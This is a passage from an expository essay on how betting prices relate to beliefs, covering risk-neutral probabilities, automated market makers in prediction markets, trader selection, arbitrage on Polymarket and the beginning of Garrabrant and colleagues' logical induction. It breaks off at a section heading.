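A more optimistic manager, with a credence of 0.7, would hold 10.44 shares and still value the licence at $25.07. A manager with a credence of 0.5 and a risk tolerance of about $618 would also hold 10.44 shares, so we can't work out a manager's credence from the shareholding alone. Nau and McCardle find the same thing in a larger model with many investors and securities, where we can infer an investor's beliefs from their holdings only if we already know their risk tolerance.

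### Trade makes prices agree

The manager adjusts to prices set by other people, who are adjusting in the same way. Suppose Vera has a neighbour, Leo, with the same wealth and utility function but a credence of 0.7 in a dry summer. Before they trade, Vera's price for the dry-summer claim is 0.67 and Leo's is 0.82. Each is coherent, but a dealer could buy claims from Vera at 0.67 and sell them to Leo at 0.82, so together they are open to arbitrage.

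Vera and Leo can keep that profit by trading directly. Each claim Vera sells leaves her poorer in a dry summer and richer in a wet one, which raises her price for the next claim. Buying has the opposite effect on Leo's wealth, so his price falls. If Vera sells Leo two-thirds of a claim for 0.5, their prices become equal.

| | Vera | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in a dry summer | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Wealth before trading (dry, wet) | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
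| Price before trading | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Wealth after trading (dry, wet) | 0.83, 2.5 | 1.17, 1.5 |
| Price after trading | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both now quote 0.75, above both their credences, because they have less money between them in dry summers. With different holdings, the common price could have fallen between their credences or below both. How closely prices follow average beliefs in real markets is a question for the study of prediction markets.

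The same process works with any number of agents and states. In a complete market without trading costs, people trade until they all have the same risk-neutral probabilities, because any remaining difference would give two of them a reason to trade. Their credences need not change, so pressure against arbitrage can make their prices agree while their beliefs still differ. Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, describes the resulting distribution as common to all the agents in the market, though it represents nobody's actual beliefs.

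This makes it hard to tell when an agent has learned something. Vera's price rose from 0.67 to 0.75 without any news about the weather. If she had also taken Leo's eagerness to buy as evidence of a drought, her price would have changed for two reasons. Nau and McCardle conclude that in such a market "learning would be indistinguishable from hedging".

An observer can still work out from Vera's prices how strong she thought a piece of evidence was, even without knowing what she believed before or after, if the observer knows that she hasn't traded and that the evidence didn't affect her wealth. Suppose that before any trading, Vera hears a forecast that she considers three times as likely to precede a dry summer as a wet one. The odds of a dry summer implied by her credence go from 1:1 to 3:1, and the odds implied by her prices go from 2:1 to 6:1. Both triple because her wealth in each state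 is unchanged, so the marginal utilities cancel.

Real people rarely have prices as exact as Vera's. Nau and McCardle point out that if they did, every chance meeting between two strangers would lead to bargaining and betting. When agents quote separate buying and selling prices, the market allows no arbitrage if and only if at least one distribution implies prices that lie between every agent's buying and selling prices. If Vera would buy the claim at 0.65 and sell it at 0.75, and Leo would buy at 0.75 and sell at 0.85, then 0.75 is the only price within both ranges, so the market has an exact price even though neither of them does.

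### Dollars and euros

The probabilities also depend on the currency. Schervish and colleagues imagine an agent who will pay a third of a dollar for a $1 claim on each of three states. A euro will be worth $1.10 in state 1, $1.20 in state 2 and $1.30 in state 3. The agent values a claim that pays 1 euro in state 3 at $1.30/3, or about $0.433, and a euro paid in every state at $1.20. The price of the state-3 claim in euros is 0.433/1.20 = 0.361, and the same calculation gives 0.306 for state 1 and 0.333 for state 2.

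If *c*(*s*) is the value of a euro in dollars in state *s*, the conversion is

*q*€(*s*) = *q*$(*s*)*c*(*s*) / Σₜ *q*$(*t*)*c*(*t*).

This has the same form as the formula for Vera's prices, with the exchange rate in place of marginal utility. Neither set of numbers is a better candidate for the agent's beliefs. Both are coherent, and Schervish and colleagues show that coherence in one currency always implies coherence in the other if the dollar price of a guaranteed euro is positive and finite.

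With infinitely many states, some properties of the probabilities don't carry over from one currency to another. In another of their examples, somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and a euro will be worth *n* dollars if that takes *n* tosses. The expected value of a euro is $2 by the usual calculation, but coherence allows a higher price for a payoff with no upper limit, and the agent chooses $4. The probabilities of the possible values of *n* add up to 1 in dollars, but in euros they are *n*/2ⁿ⁺² and add up to only ½, so the addition rule for infinitely many events fails in euros.

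### Separating belief from value

If we knew Vera's wealth in each state and her utility function, we could recover her credence from her prices. Dividing her prices by her marginal utilities gives (2/3)/1 and (1/3)/(1/2), which are equal, so her credence must be 0.5. We could also ask her to price a bet on something unrelated to her wealth, such as the weather on another continent. If her prospects are the same whether or not the event happens, an extra dollar is worth the same to her on average in both cases, so her price for a small bet is her credence.

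Both methods assume that, at a given level of wealth, money is worth the same to Vera in every state, which may be false. In a very dry summer, she might need money for medical bills, or find less to enjoy spending it on. Economists call this state-dependent utility, and it means that bets alone can't separate her beliefs from the value she places on money. Imagine a second Vera whose credence in a dry summer is only 1/3, but for whom a dollar is worth twice as much in a dry summer as in a wet one at any given level of wealth. Her products are (1/3) × 2 × 1 = 2/3 and (2/3) × ½ = 1/3, so she quotes the same prices as the first Vera. The two would accept and refuse exactly the same bets, large or small, at any level of wealth, because the doubled value of money always offsets the lower credence.

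The American statistician Leonard Savage and most later theorists tried to avoid this by imagining bets whose prizes are equally good in every state. *De Finetti was Right* (Nau 2001) argues against them. De Finetti opened his 1974 treatise by declaring that probability does not exist, meaning that it exists only in people's minds. Nau goes further and argues that although there are rates at which a person will bet, no number measures the person's beliefs separately from their attitudes to money.

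One objection to Savage is that his imaginary bets can require impossible prizes. *De Finetti was Right* gives the example of time with one's spouse in a state where the spouse has died. A second, practical objection is that even if we could measure someone's credences with prizes of pure utility, that person would still have to act on them by buying and selling real things, whose prices and availability differ from state to state. The first objection seems stronger. It shows that Savage's method depends on an assumption that no choice could test, but it doesn't show that Vera has no credence. The two Veras differ, if at all, in what they expect, and there are ways other than bets to find out what someone expects.

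### Whether the separation matters

Kadane and Winkler thought it "startling and unreasonable" that a market would make everybody's measured probabilities the same. Nau and McCardle reply that a theory of rational behaviour doesn't need to separate beliefs from values. The manager can decide about the licence using the market's weight of 0.4 and then adjust the shareholding by judgement or rule of thumb, without writing down a credence or a utility function. This has advantages in a company, where it may be unclear whether the manager's or the shareholders' utility should count.

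They compare the situation to thermodynamics. Physicists can't measure the entropy of a gas directly, but they can measure its temperature, which evens out as energy flows from hot parts to cold ones. Expected utility corresponds to entropy, wealth to energy, and risk-neutral probabilities, which even out through trade, to the reciprocal of temperature. The analogy works well for expected utility as a whole, which an observer could in principle reconstruct from Vera's prices at many levels of wealth. It works less well for credence, which is only one factor in expected utility and, as the second Vera shows, can stay hidden however many prices the observer collects.

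Nau and McCardle also argue that people learn to behave rationally by adapting to the market. In their account, people pick up habits and rules of thumb by imitation, rather than being born with probabilities, utilities and the ability to calculate with them. Arbitrageurs take money from those whose rules leave them exploitable, and those who adapt come to behave as if they were maximising expected utility, however they actually make decisions.

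They argue that this is plausible but offer no data on how traders actually change. The account also predicts only that a manager who adapts to the market will learn to value the licence at $25.07, which requires a weight of 0.4 on good conditions. A manager with no opinion about conditions could learn to do the same by copying competitors. This kind of adaptation explains how an agent acquires the market's prices, but a credence of 0.5 or 0.7 has to come from something else, such as experience of good and bad years.

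People often want to know the credences. A local council deciding whether to build a reservoir needs to know how likely a drought is. If it used the price of Vera and Leo's claims, it would plan for a 75% chance when neither farmer puts it above 70%. Financial economists face a similar problem, because asset prices combine investors' beliefs with their attitudes to risk. Chen et al. (2020), in *Robust identification of investor beliefs*, try to recover the beliefs from the prices. Without strong assumptions, they can only find a range of beliefs that fit. Surveys of what investors expect can narrow the range, but such data are usually too sparse to identify the beliefs exactly.

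Experimental evidence also suggests that people's bets can differ from their judgements of probability even when no outside wealth is involved. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, compared bets on people's own judgements with bets on chance events of the same probability. People who felt they knew the subject preferred to bet on their own judgement, and paid a significant premium to do so. Heath and Tversky attribute this to the credit people expect for being right and the blame they expect for being wrong. If so, betting rates reflect more than belief and the value of money. The comparison also depends on asking people how likely they think something is, which would make no sense if their betting rates were the only probabilities they had. A defender of Nau could answer that a spoken judgement is just another piece of behaviour, though one that the theory of betting rates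 doesn't explain.

Nau's recent work leaves some room for this. Nau still holds in the 2025 book that economic behaviour doesn't generally reveal pure belief and that this need not be a problem. But in the book's announcement, *New book*, Nau (2025) concedes that the focus on money payoffs is restrictive and that the book doesn't try to model the decision-maker's psychology. The book concentrates on situations where people routinely put their judgements into numbers for others to act on. A theory with that scope can reasonably leave out Vera's credence, but it gives us no reason to think she doesn't have one.

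## Prediction markets: how prices combine many beliefs and learn

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade claims on future events and others use the prices as forecasts. A council could open one to estimate the chance of a drought. These forecasts have a good record. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) cites a study in which the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people trade claims on US presidential elections, beat major opinion polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. Markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight.

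People who bet on an election often have little else riding on the result, so the value of money distorts their prices less than it did Vera's. But they disagree, and the market price may not match what any of them believes. What the price represents depends on how the market sets it.

### A market maker that follows a formula

An ordinary betting market needs two people who want opposite sides of the same bet, and on an obscure question there may be no such pair. Hanson's solution is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price for every outcome and trades with anyone. A sponsor who wants the forecast covers the program's losses.

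Suppose there are *n* possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, and the program has sold *q*ᵢ claims on outcome *i*. It calculates

*C*(*q*) = *b* ln Σᵢ exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*)

before and after each trade, and charges the trader the difference. The patron chooses the positive number *b*. The price of a very small purchase is the slope of *C*:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*ⱼ/*b*).

With *b* = 100, two outcomes and no claims sold yet, *C* is 100 ln 2, or about 69.3, and each outcome has a price of 0.50. If a trader buys 50 claims on the first outcome, *C* rises to 97.4, so the trader pays about 28.1. The price of that outcome rises to 0.62. With *b* = 10, the same purchase would push the price above 0.99. A larger *b* makes the price harder to move but exposes the patron to larger losses.

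Hanson derived this market maker from the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule that gives a forecaster *b* ln *p* when an outcome they gave probability *p* happens. Anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one if they agree to pay the old forecast's score in return for the new one's. Someone who moves an outcome's price from *p* to *p*′ therefore gains *b* ln(*p*′/*p*) if that outcome happens. For the buyer of the 50 claims, this is 100 ln(0.622/0.5), or 21.9, which equals the payoff of 50 minus the 28.1 they paid. Because the score is proper, a trader who cares only about the expected profit from this one trade should move the price to their own credence, so someone with a credence of 0.62 would buy the 50 claims and stop.

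When many people trade in turn, each pays the previous trader's score, so the patron pays only the difference between the last score and the first. The program starts with a price of 1/*n* on every outcome, and no final price can exceed 1. The patron's loss is therefore at most

*b* ln 1 − *b* ln(1/*n*) = *b* ln *n*.

In the example, the patron can lose at most 69.3, however many people trade. With 1,000 outcomes, the limit would be 691. The patron pays the most when the traders end up certain of the right answer, which is also when the forecast is most valuable.

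The program's prices are coherent because exponentials are always positive and dividing them by their sum makes the prices add up to 1. Large trades can't guarantee a profit either, even though the price moves during the trade. Since *C* curves upwards, any bundle of claims costs at least as much as it would at the prices quoted before the trade, and that amount is its expected payoff when those prices are used as probabilities. No bundle can pay more than its expected payoff in every outcome, so there is no Dutch book. A trader also can't profit by buying claims and immediately selling them back, because *C* depends only on how many claims are outstanding.

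The formula keeps the prices coherent even if the traders are foolish, but any knowledge in the prices has to come from them.

### Trades as training data

The same formula was already familiar in machine learning. In a standard problem called learning from expert advice, a program has *N* experts to choose among. In each round it divides its trust between them, using weights that add up to 1. Each expert then suffers a loss between 0 and 1, and the program suffers the weighted average. The program's regret is its total loss minus that of the best expert. The exponential-weights algorithm gives expert *i* the weight

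*w*ᵢ = exp(−*ηL*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−*ηL*ⱼ),

where *L*ᵢ is the expert's total loss so far and *η* is the learning rate.

*A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) shows that these weights are Hanson's prices. In the corresponding market, each expert is an outcome. When an expert incurs a loss, a trader sells claims on that expert to the market maker in proportion to the loss. The expert's price falls, and the prices after each round are the weights the algorithm would use.

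The patron's loss bound then becomes a bound on regret. After *T* rounds, the regret is at most

(ln *N*)/*η* + *ηT*.

The first term is the patron's maximum loss, *b* ln *N*, in different units. The second accounts for the price moving during each trade. Setting *η* to √(ln *N*/*T*) gives a regret of at most 2√(*T* ln *N*). With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the program loses at most 96 more than the best expert, or less than 0.1 per round, even if an adversary chooses the losses.

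Chen and Vaughan also show that other market makers of this kind correspond to other learning algorithms, provided their cost functions curve upwards as *C* does. The cost function determines how strongly the algorithm resists shifting all its weight to the leading expert. In *Efficient Market Making via Convex Optimization, and a Connection to Online Learning* (2013), Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan design similar markets for cases with few contracts but too many outcomes to list.

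The market maker therefore learns, in a definite sense, from its customers' trades. It takes those trades as given, just as the regret bound takes the losses as given, so if the customers are misinformed, it will learn their mistakes.

### Bettors who reinvest their winnings

A market can also learn without a patron or a formula if traders lose influence when they bet badly. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies a market in which every trader is a Kelly bettor, who bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. Each bettor takes the price as given and has no other wealth that depends on the event.

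At a price of *p*, a bettor whose credence *p*ᵢ is higher than the price stakes a fraction (*p*ᵢ − *p*)/(1 − *p*) of their wealth on the event. A bettor with a lower credence stakes (*p* − *p*ᵢ)/*p* against it. In both cases, a bettor with wealth *w*ᵢ wants to hold

*w*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

claims, where a negative number means selling short. Every buyer needs a seller, so these quantities must add up to zero. If we measure wealth as a share of the total, it follows that

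*p* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ.

The price is the average credence, weighted by wealth. Two equally rich bettors with credences of 0.8 and 0.5 would trade at 0.65.

| | First bettor | Second bettor |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of all wealth before the bet | 50% | 50% |
| Fraction of own wealth staked | 43% for | 23% against |
| Share of all wealth if the event happens | 61.5% | 38.5% |
| Share of all wealth if it does not | 28.6% | 71.4% |

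Vera and Leo were also maximising the expected logarithm of their wealth. If the weather didn't affect their wealth, they would trade at 0.60, midway between their credences, instead of at 0.75.

If the event happens, bettor *i*'s share of the wealth becomes *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ/*p*. If it doesn't, the share becomes *w*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/(1 − *p*). These are the formulas of Bayes' rule, with the bettor's share of the wealth as the prior probability that the bettor is right. If the event happens and the bettors then bet on a similar event, with their credences still at 0.8 and 0.5, the new price is 0.615 × 0.8 + 0.385 × 0.5 = 0.685. A Bayesian who first thought that 0.8 and 0.5 were equally likely to be the true probability would also have moved from 0.65 to 0.685.

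We can use this to compare the market with its best bettor over many events. A forecaster's log loss on an event is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so confident mistakes are very costly. Let *L* be the total log loss of the market's prices and *L*ᵢ that of bettor *i*. Each event multiplies bettor *i*'s share of the wealth by the probability that *i* gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the market gave to it. After any number of events, the share is therefore

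*w*ᵢ exp(*L* − *L*ᵢ),

where *w*ᵢ is now the starting share. Nobody can own more than all the wealth, so this is at most 1. Taking logarithms gives

*L* ≤ *L*ᵢ + ln(1/*w*ᵢ).

This bound holds for every bettor, including the best one. With 100 bettors who start with equal wealth, the market's total log loss exceeds the best bettor's by at most ln 100, or about 4.6. Over 1,000 events, that is less than 0.005 per event. The proof assumes nothing about how outcomes are produced, so the bound holds even if an adversary picks them.

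Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 bettors who started with equal wealth and had randomly chosen credences that never changed. The event had a true probability of 0.5 in each round. In one run, it happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and by then wealth was concentrated around a credence of two-thirds, almost exactly as a Bayesian's belief would be after the same evidence. Over 150 rounds, the price stayed very close to the observed frequency of the event.

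None of these bettors learned anything, yet the price responded to evidence as a Bayesian's credence would. Vera and Leo's trading led them to agree on prices, but here the price also comes to depend on who has been right. The price still cannot go outside the range of the bettors' credences. If nobody's credence is above 0.8, the price will never rise above 0.8, however often the event happens.

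Professional gamblers usually stake only part of what Kelly's rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fraction *λ* of that amount is the same as following the full rule with a credence of *λp*ᵢ + (1 − *λ*)*p*, a weighted average of the bettor's own credence *p*ᵢ and the market price *p*. A cautious bettor therefore acts like someone who partly defers to the market. When they simulated bettors with *λ* = 0.2, the price kept fluctuating long after the observed frequency had settled down. It closely followed a frequency that gave each round 4% less weight than the next, so the price depended too much on recent events.

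### Reading a belief from a price

The Kelly bettors' price is an average because of how they choose their stakes. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) instead models traders who care only about expected profit and have fixed budgets unrelated to their credences. Anyone who thinks a claim is underpriced spends their whole budget on it, and everyone else spends theirs on the opposite claim.

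At a price of 0.6, a dollar buys 1/0.6 claims on the event or 1/0.4 claims against it, so the numbers of claims on the two sides can match only if 60% of the money is on the event. We can therefore infer from the price only that traders with 60% of the money have credences above 0.6. The mean credence could be about 0.36, if those traders' credences are just above 0.6 and everyone else's are near zero, or about 0.84, if those traders are almost certain of the event and everyone else's credences are just below 0.6. In general, a price of *π* is compatible with any mean between *π*² and 2*π* − *π*². The range is widest at a price of 0.5, where it runs from 0.25 to 0.75.

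Letting traders learn from the price does not necessarily help. If each trader moves their credence only part of the way towards the price, they stay on the same side of it and make the same bet as before.

In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied to an earlier version of Manski's paper, arguing that people who dislike risk don't stake everything on a small disagreement. With logarithmic utility, the price equals the mean credence if wealth and credence are unrelated, and otherwise equals the wealth-weighted mean. For several other attitudes to risk, they calculated that the price was typically within one percentage point of the mean when credences were spread evenly over a range of ten percentage points. The gap was larger when credences were more widely spread or the price was near 0 or 1.

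It also had a consistent direction. Traders more cautious than Kelly bettors stake large amounts only when they strongly disagree with the price, so traders with extreme credences have more influence, and the price moves towards 0 or 1. With less cautious traders, the price moves towards 0.5.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz took their evidence from the eve of the 2004 US presidential election. A claim on George W. Bush's re-election cost $0.55 on the betting exchange Tradesports, while polls found that about 62% of people thought Bush the more likely winner. The mean credence consistent with both numbers ranged from about 0.54 to 0.59, depending on assumptions about risk and the spread of opinion.

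They also had 1.4 million probabilities from a football forecasting contest that used a proper scoring rule. The market prices for the same games were close to the contestants' average probabilities, though slightly further from 0.5, as we would expect if traders were cautious. This comparison assumes that contestants and traders had similar beliefs.

A third data set gives more support to Manski. In a survey, Americans put the chance that a stock fund would rise at least 10% over the next year at 31% on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulated a market of traders with beliefs this diverse, the price depended heavily on how much risk the traders were willing to take.

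The two sides agree on the mathematics. Manski accepts the result for logarithmic utility in the final version of his paper, and Gjerstad (2005), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, likewise finds that both risk aversion and the distribution of beliefs affect the price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz have the better case when the market is busy, opinions are fairly close together, and the price is not extreme. But even then the price approximates an average, and a group divided between credences of 0.2 and 0.8 can have an average that none of its members would accept.

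### Which traders survive

Reweighting Kelly bettors by their success resembles the market selection hypothesis, an old conjecture in economics that traders with inaccurate beliefs lose their money to better-informed traders until only those with correct beliefs are left.

*Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2009) reviews research on the hypothesis. In 1992, Lawrence Blume and David Easley found that if everyone saves at the same rate, the market favours traders who bet like a well-informed Kelly bettor. A trader with correct beliefs but a different attitude to risk could be driven out. In 2000, Alvaro Sandroni let traders choose how much to save and showed that in a complete market where everyone is equally patient, only traders with correct beliefs survive, under mild conditions on their attitudes to risk.

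Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give each trader a survival index that combines patience with accuracy:

ln *β*ᵢ − Σₛ *ρ*(*s*) ln(*ρ*(*s*)/*ρ*ᵢ(*s*)).

Here *ρ*(*s*) is the true probability of state *s*, *ρ*ᵢ(*s*) is the trader's credence, and *β*ᵢ is the trader's discount factor, which is closer to 1 for more patient traders. The sum is how much the trader's average log loss exceeds that of someone who knows the true probabilities. In a complete market whose total resources stay within fixed limits, every trader whose index is below the highest eventually consumes almost nothing.

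A patient trader can therefore outlast a well-informed one. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5 in every period. One trader knows this and has a discount factor of 0.95, which gives an index of −0.051. Another has a credence of 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98, which gives an index of −0.041. The second trader loses money on bets but saves enough to make up for it. If total wealth is the same in every state, the price converges to 0.6 rather than the true 0.5.

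Selection can also make a good forecast worse. Suppose two equally rich and equally patient Kelly bettors have credences of 0.4 and 0.6, and the true probability is again 0.5. Their errors cancel out, so the first price is exactly right. But each time the event happens, the ratio of the second bettor's wealth to the first's rises by a factor of 1.5, and each time it doesn't happen, the ratio falls by the same factor. Once the event has happened ten more times than it has failed to happen, which is not unusual over a few hundred rounds, the second bettor is 58 times as rich as the first and the price is almost 0.6. In *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, Massari makes the general point that a market which selects its most accurate trader loses the benefit of averaging out opposite biases. Massari's remedy is for some traders to take account of the market's consensus when they form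 their beliefs.

The results of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley also depend on complete markets, because a mistaken trader loses money only if there is a way to bet on the mistake. In the earlier market, with a bond at 1 and a stock at 0.8, suppose the three states have true probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, but one trader believes they are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Both distributions give the stock an expected payoff of 0.8. If this trader and a well-informed one have the same income in every state and dislike risk, neither wants to trade, so the mistake costs nothing. If an exchange then introduced the state-1 claim, the mistaken trader would sell it at prices well below 0.3 and lose money on average.

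Coury and Sciubba prove that this is typical of incomplete markets. For any trader who survives, there are incorrect beliefs that would have led to the same trades. They also construct cases where a trader with incorrect beliefs survives alongside a more patient and better-informed one. In these cases, prices would change if the mistaken trader learned the truth. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley likewise find that attitudes to risk can matter for survival when markets are incomplete.

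For a learning system that contains a market, this means that losses will correct only the beliefs its traders can bet on.

### When events depend on one another

Hanson's formula guarantees coherence within one market. If an exchange runs separate markets on related events, their prices can be incoherent together even when each market is coherent on its own. For example, one market might price the claim that a candidate wins by more than five points at 0.40, while another prices the claim that the same candidate wins at all at 0.35. A trader who sells the first claim and buys the second makes at least 0.05 whatever the result.

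The obvious remedy is a single market over every combination of results. This needn't cost the patron any more money. With *b* = 100, the patron could lose up to 20 × 69.3, or 1,386, on twenty separate yes-or-no markets, and the same amount, 100 ln(2²⁰), on one market over all 1,048,576 combinations. Hanson also shows that in the combined market, a bet that it will rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday leaves the price of rain on Monday unchanged. When there are at least three outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only market scoring rule with this property.

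The prices are hard to compute. Before anyone trades, all the combinations have equal weight, so the price of a statement about the twenty results is the fraction of combinations that make it true. Pricing any such statement exactly therefore requires counting the solutions to arbitrary logical puzzles. Computer scientists call problems at least this hard #P-hard, and nobody knows an efficient method for them.

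Restricting the bets often doesn't make prices easy to compute. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, report that Hanson's prices are #P-hard to compute even if traders can bet only that one candidate will finish ahead of another, or that two particular events will both happen. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the hardness result to a class of market makers that use other formulas. A program can efficiently price some other bets, such as those on who wins each round of a knockout tournament. For bets that a number will fall within a given range, *Designing Automated Market Makers for Combinatorial Securities* (2024) gives a method whose running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible values.

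In harder cases, a practical answer is to remove some of the arbitrage and leave the rest to the traders. Abernethy and colleagues do this for a race in which people bet on which of two horses will finish ahead. Prices are coherent if they are averages over possible finishing orders, but checking this is too hard when there are many horses. So their market maker enforces only two simple rules. The prices of "A beats B" and "B beats A" must add up to 1, and for any three horses, the prices of "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" must add up to at least 1.

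The second rule blocks the most obvious arbitrage. In any finishing order, at least one of those three claims pays out. If each cost 0.1, a trader could buy all three for 0.3 and be sure of receiving at least 1. The two rules exclude every incoherent set of prices for up to four horses, but allow some in larger fields.

Abernethy and colleagues prove that the remaining arbitrage does not change the bound on the patron's loss if the opening prices are coherent. Prices become incoherent only when a trader pushes them out of the coherent region, and that trader would have made more money in every outcome by stopping at its edge. The next trader can move the prices back for a guaranteed profit, which the first trader has in effect paid for. If the market maker instead rules out so many prices that they can no longer reach some outcome's payoffs, its possible loss has no limit.

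This arrangement leaves the difficult computation to anyone who can profit from doing it. The coherence of the prices depends on how much work the traders can and will do. Logical induction applies this idea to mathematical sentences.

### Arbitrage on a real exchange

In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri, Kiffer and colleagues (2025) looked for two kinds of arbitrage on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market that runs on a blockchain. One arises within a single market when the prices of its outcomes don't add up to 1, as in de Finetti's contest with prices totalling 0.90. The other combines related markets, as in the example of the candidate's winning margin. They estimate that traders made about $40 million in profit from the two kinds together during the period they studied.

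Finding the second kind is much harder. Directly comparing two markets with *n* and *m* conditions takes on the order of 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ checks, or about a million if each market has ten conditions. An exchange with thousands of markets has far too many pairs to check them all this way.

The $40 million is evidence that prices on a large exchange are incoherent often enough for people to make a business of correcting them, but it doesn't measure how far prices are from coherent at a typical moment. Measuring that requires the offers available at each moment as well as the completed trades. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) uses frequent snapshots of the order book, the list of all current offers to buy and sell, for bets on professional basketball. Basketball made up nearly 30% of Polymarket's sports activity in 2025, and the regular season's 1,230 games provide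 many similar markets with the same settlement rules.

They found that the main limit on riskless profit was the small number of claims available at favourable prices. Suppose a claim that pays $1 if the home team wins costs $0.48, and a claim that pays $1 if the visitors win costs $0.50. Buying both guarantees a profit of $0.02. But if only 40 of each are available at those prices, the total profit is 80 cents, and buying more would push the prices up until the profit disappeared. A small incoherence can therefore persist because removing it isn't worth anyone's time.

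The settlement date also matters. If a full set of claims on an election a year away costs 0.97, buying it guarantees a return of about 3%. A trader who could earn 4% on a bank deposit would make more from the deposit, so the prices allow no arbitrage even though they add up to less than 1.

Two exchanges may also define the same event differently, so a gap between their prices isn't always an arbitrage. Suppose Polymarket sells a claim that there will be a ceasefire by June for 0.60, and Kalshi, an American exchange, sells a claim that there won't be one for 0.35. Buying both costs 0.95 and is certain to return 1 only if the exchanges define a ceasefire the same way. If Polymarket's rules require a signed agreement and Kalshi's require only that the fighting stops, an unsigned truce would make both claims worthless.

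## Logical induction: pricing mathematical claims before they are proved

The traders on Polymarket made money from logical relations between contracts that the exchange had priced separately. Mathematical claims have many such relations, and some take centuries to find. An agent that is coherent in de Finetti's sense would have to know them all from the start.

Most people who haven't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π would price the claim that it is a 7 at 0.1. The rules of probability don't allow this, because they don't let an agent price a statement lower than anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so the agent must be as sure of it as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is something else, the agent must price the claim at 0.

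Extra computing power doesn't solve this. Coherent prices for all the sentences of arithmetic would be 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that arithmetic refutes, and logicians have proved that no program can separate the two sets. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. Some later writers required an agent to respect a logical relation only once it had proved it, but that leaves open what the prices should be before then.

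In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) weaken the trader instead of the prices. Their agent only has to deny unlimited profits to traders that a computer can run reasonably quickly. They call a sequence of prices that meets this requirement a logical inductor, and give a program that produces one.

### What the traders may do

The agent publishes a price each day for every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A claim on a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true. Its price can change between days without any new observation, because the agent has had longer to think.

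A second program, the deductive process, publishes a slowly growing list of proved sentences. In the standard example, the list for day *n* contains every sentence that can be proved in at most *n* characters from Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. The agent's task is to price sentences sensibly before they reach the list.

A trader is also a program. It is efficiently computable if the time it needs to prepare its order for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The order is a formula that gives the number of claims to buy or sell at any prices, including that day's. For example, a trader might compare the prices of a sentence *S* and the equivalent sentence "not not *S*", then buy the cheaper and sell the more expensive. If *S* costs 0.30 and "not not *S*" costs 0.34, it buys 0.04 of a claim on *S* and sells 0.04 of a claim on "not not *S*". It can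 do this without determining whether *S* is true or what *S* means.

The formula must be continuous, so that a small change in the prices makes only a small change in the order. Without this rule there might be no workable prices, because some sentences are about the prices themselves. One example is "The price of this sentence on day 100 will be below 0.5". A trader who buys one claim at any price below 0.5 and sells one at any other price will profit whatever the price is. At 0.49 the sentence is true and the trader gains 0.51, while at 0.5 it is false and the trader gains 0.5. If the order must change continuously from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which the trader does nothing.

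### Profits on bets that may never settle

The deductive process may never prove or refute a given sentence, so Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings without waiting for a result. They define a world as an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. A world is plausible on day *n* if its assignments obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and make every sentence the deductive process has published so far true. Many plausible worlds contain contradictions that nobody has found yet. The trader's net worth can differ between plausible worlds.

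A trader exploits the prices if its net worth, across all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 forever, a trader buys one share of the claim each day, and the proof appears on day 10. On day 9 the trader is $4.50 down in the worst plausible world, where the claim is false. On day 10 the proof rules out that world, and the trader is $5 up in every world that remains. It gains another 50 cents every day after that.

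A trader can also exploit prices on claims that never pay. Suppose "*S* or *T*" is provable in arithmetic, but neither *S* nor *T* is. A trader buys ten claims on *S* at $0.20 each and ten on *T* at $0.30 each, for a total of $5. Once "*S* or *T*" has been proved, at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the trader's claims are worth at least $10.

The definition tolerates a lot of incoherence. Someone who prices Fermat's Last Theorem at 0.9 is open to a Dutch book, but a trader who buys that one claim and makes 10 cents hasn't exploited them in this sense. To do that, the trader would have to keep finding such mistakes without ever risking more than a fixed amount.

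### Setting prices that no trader can beat

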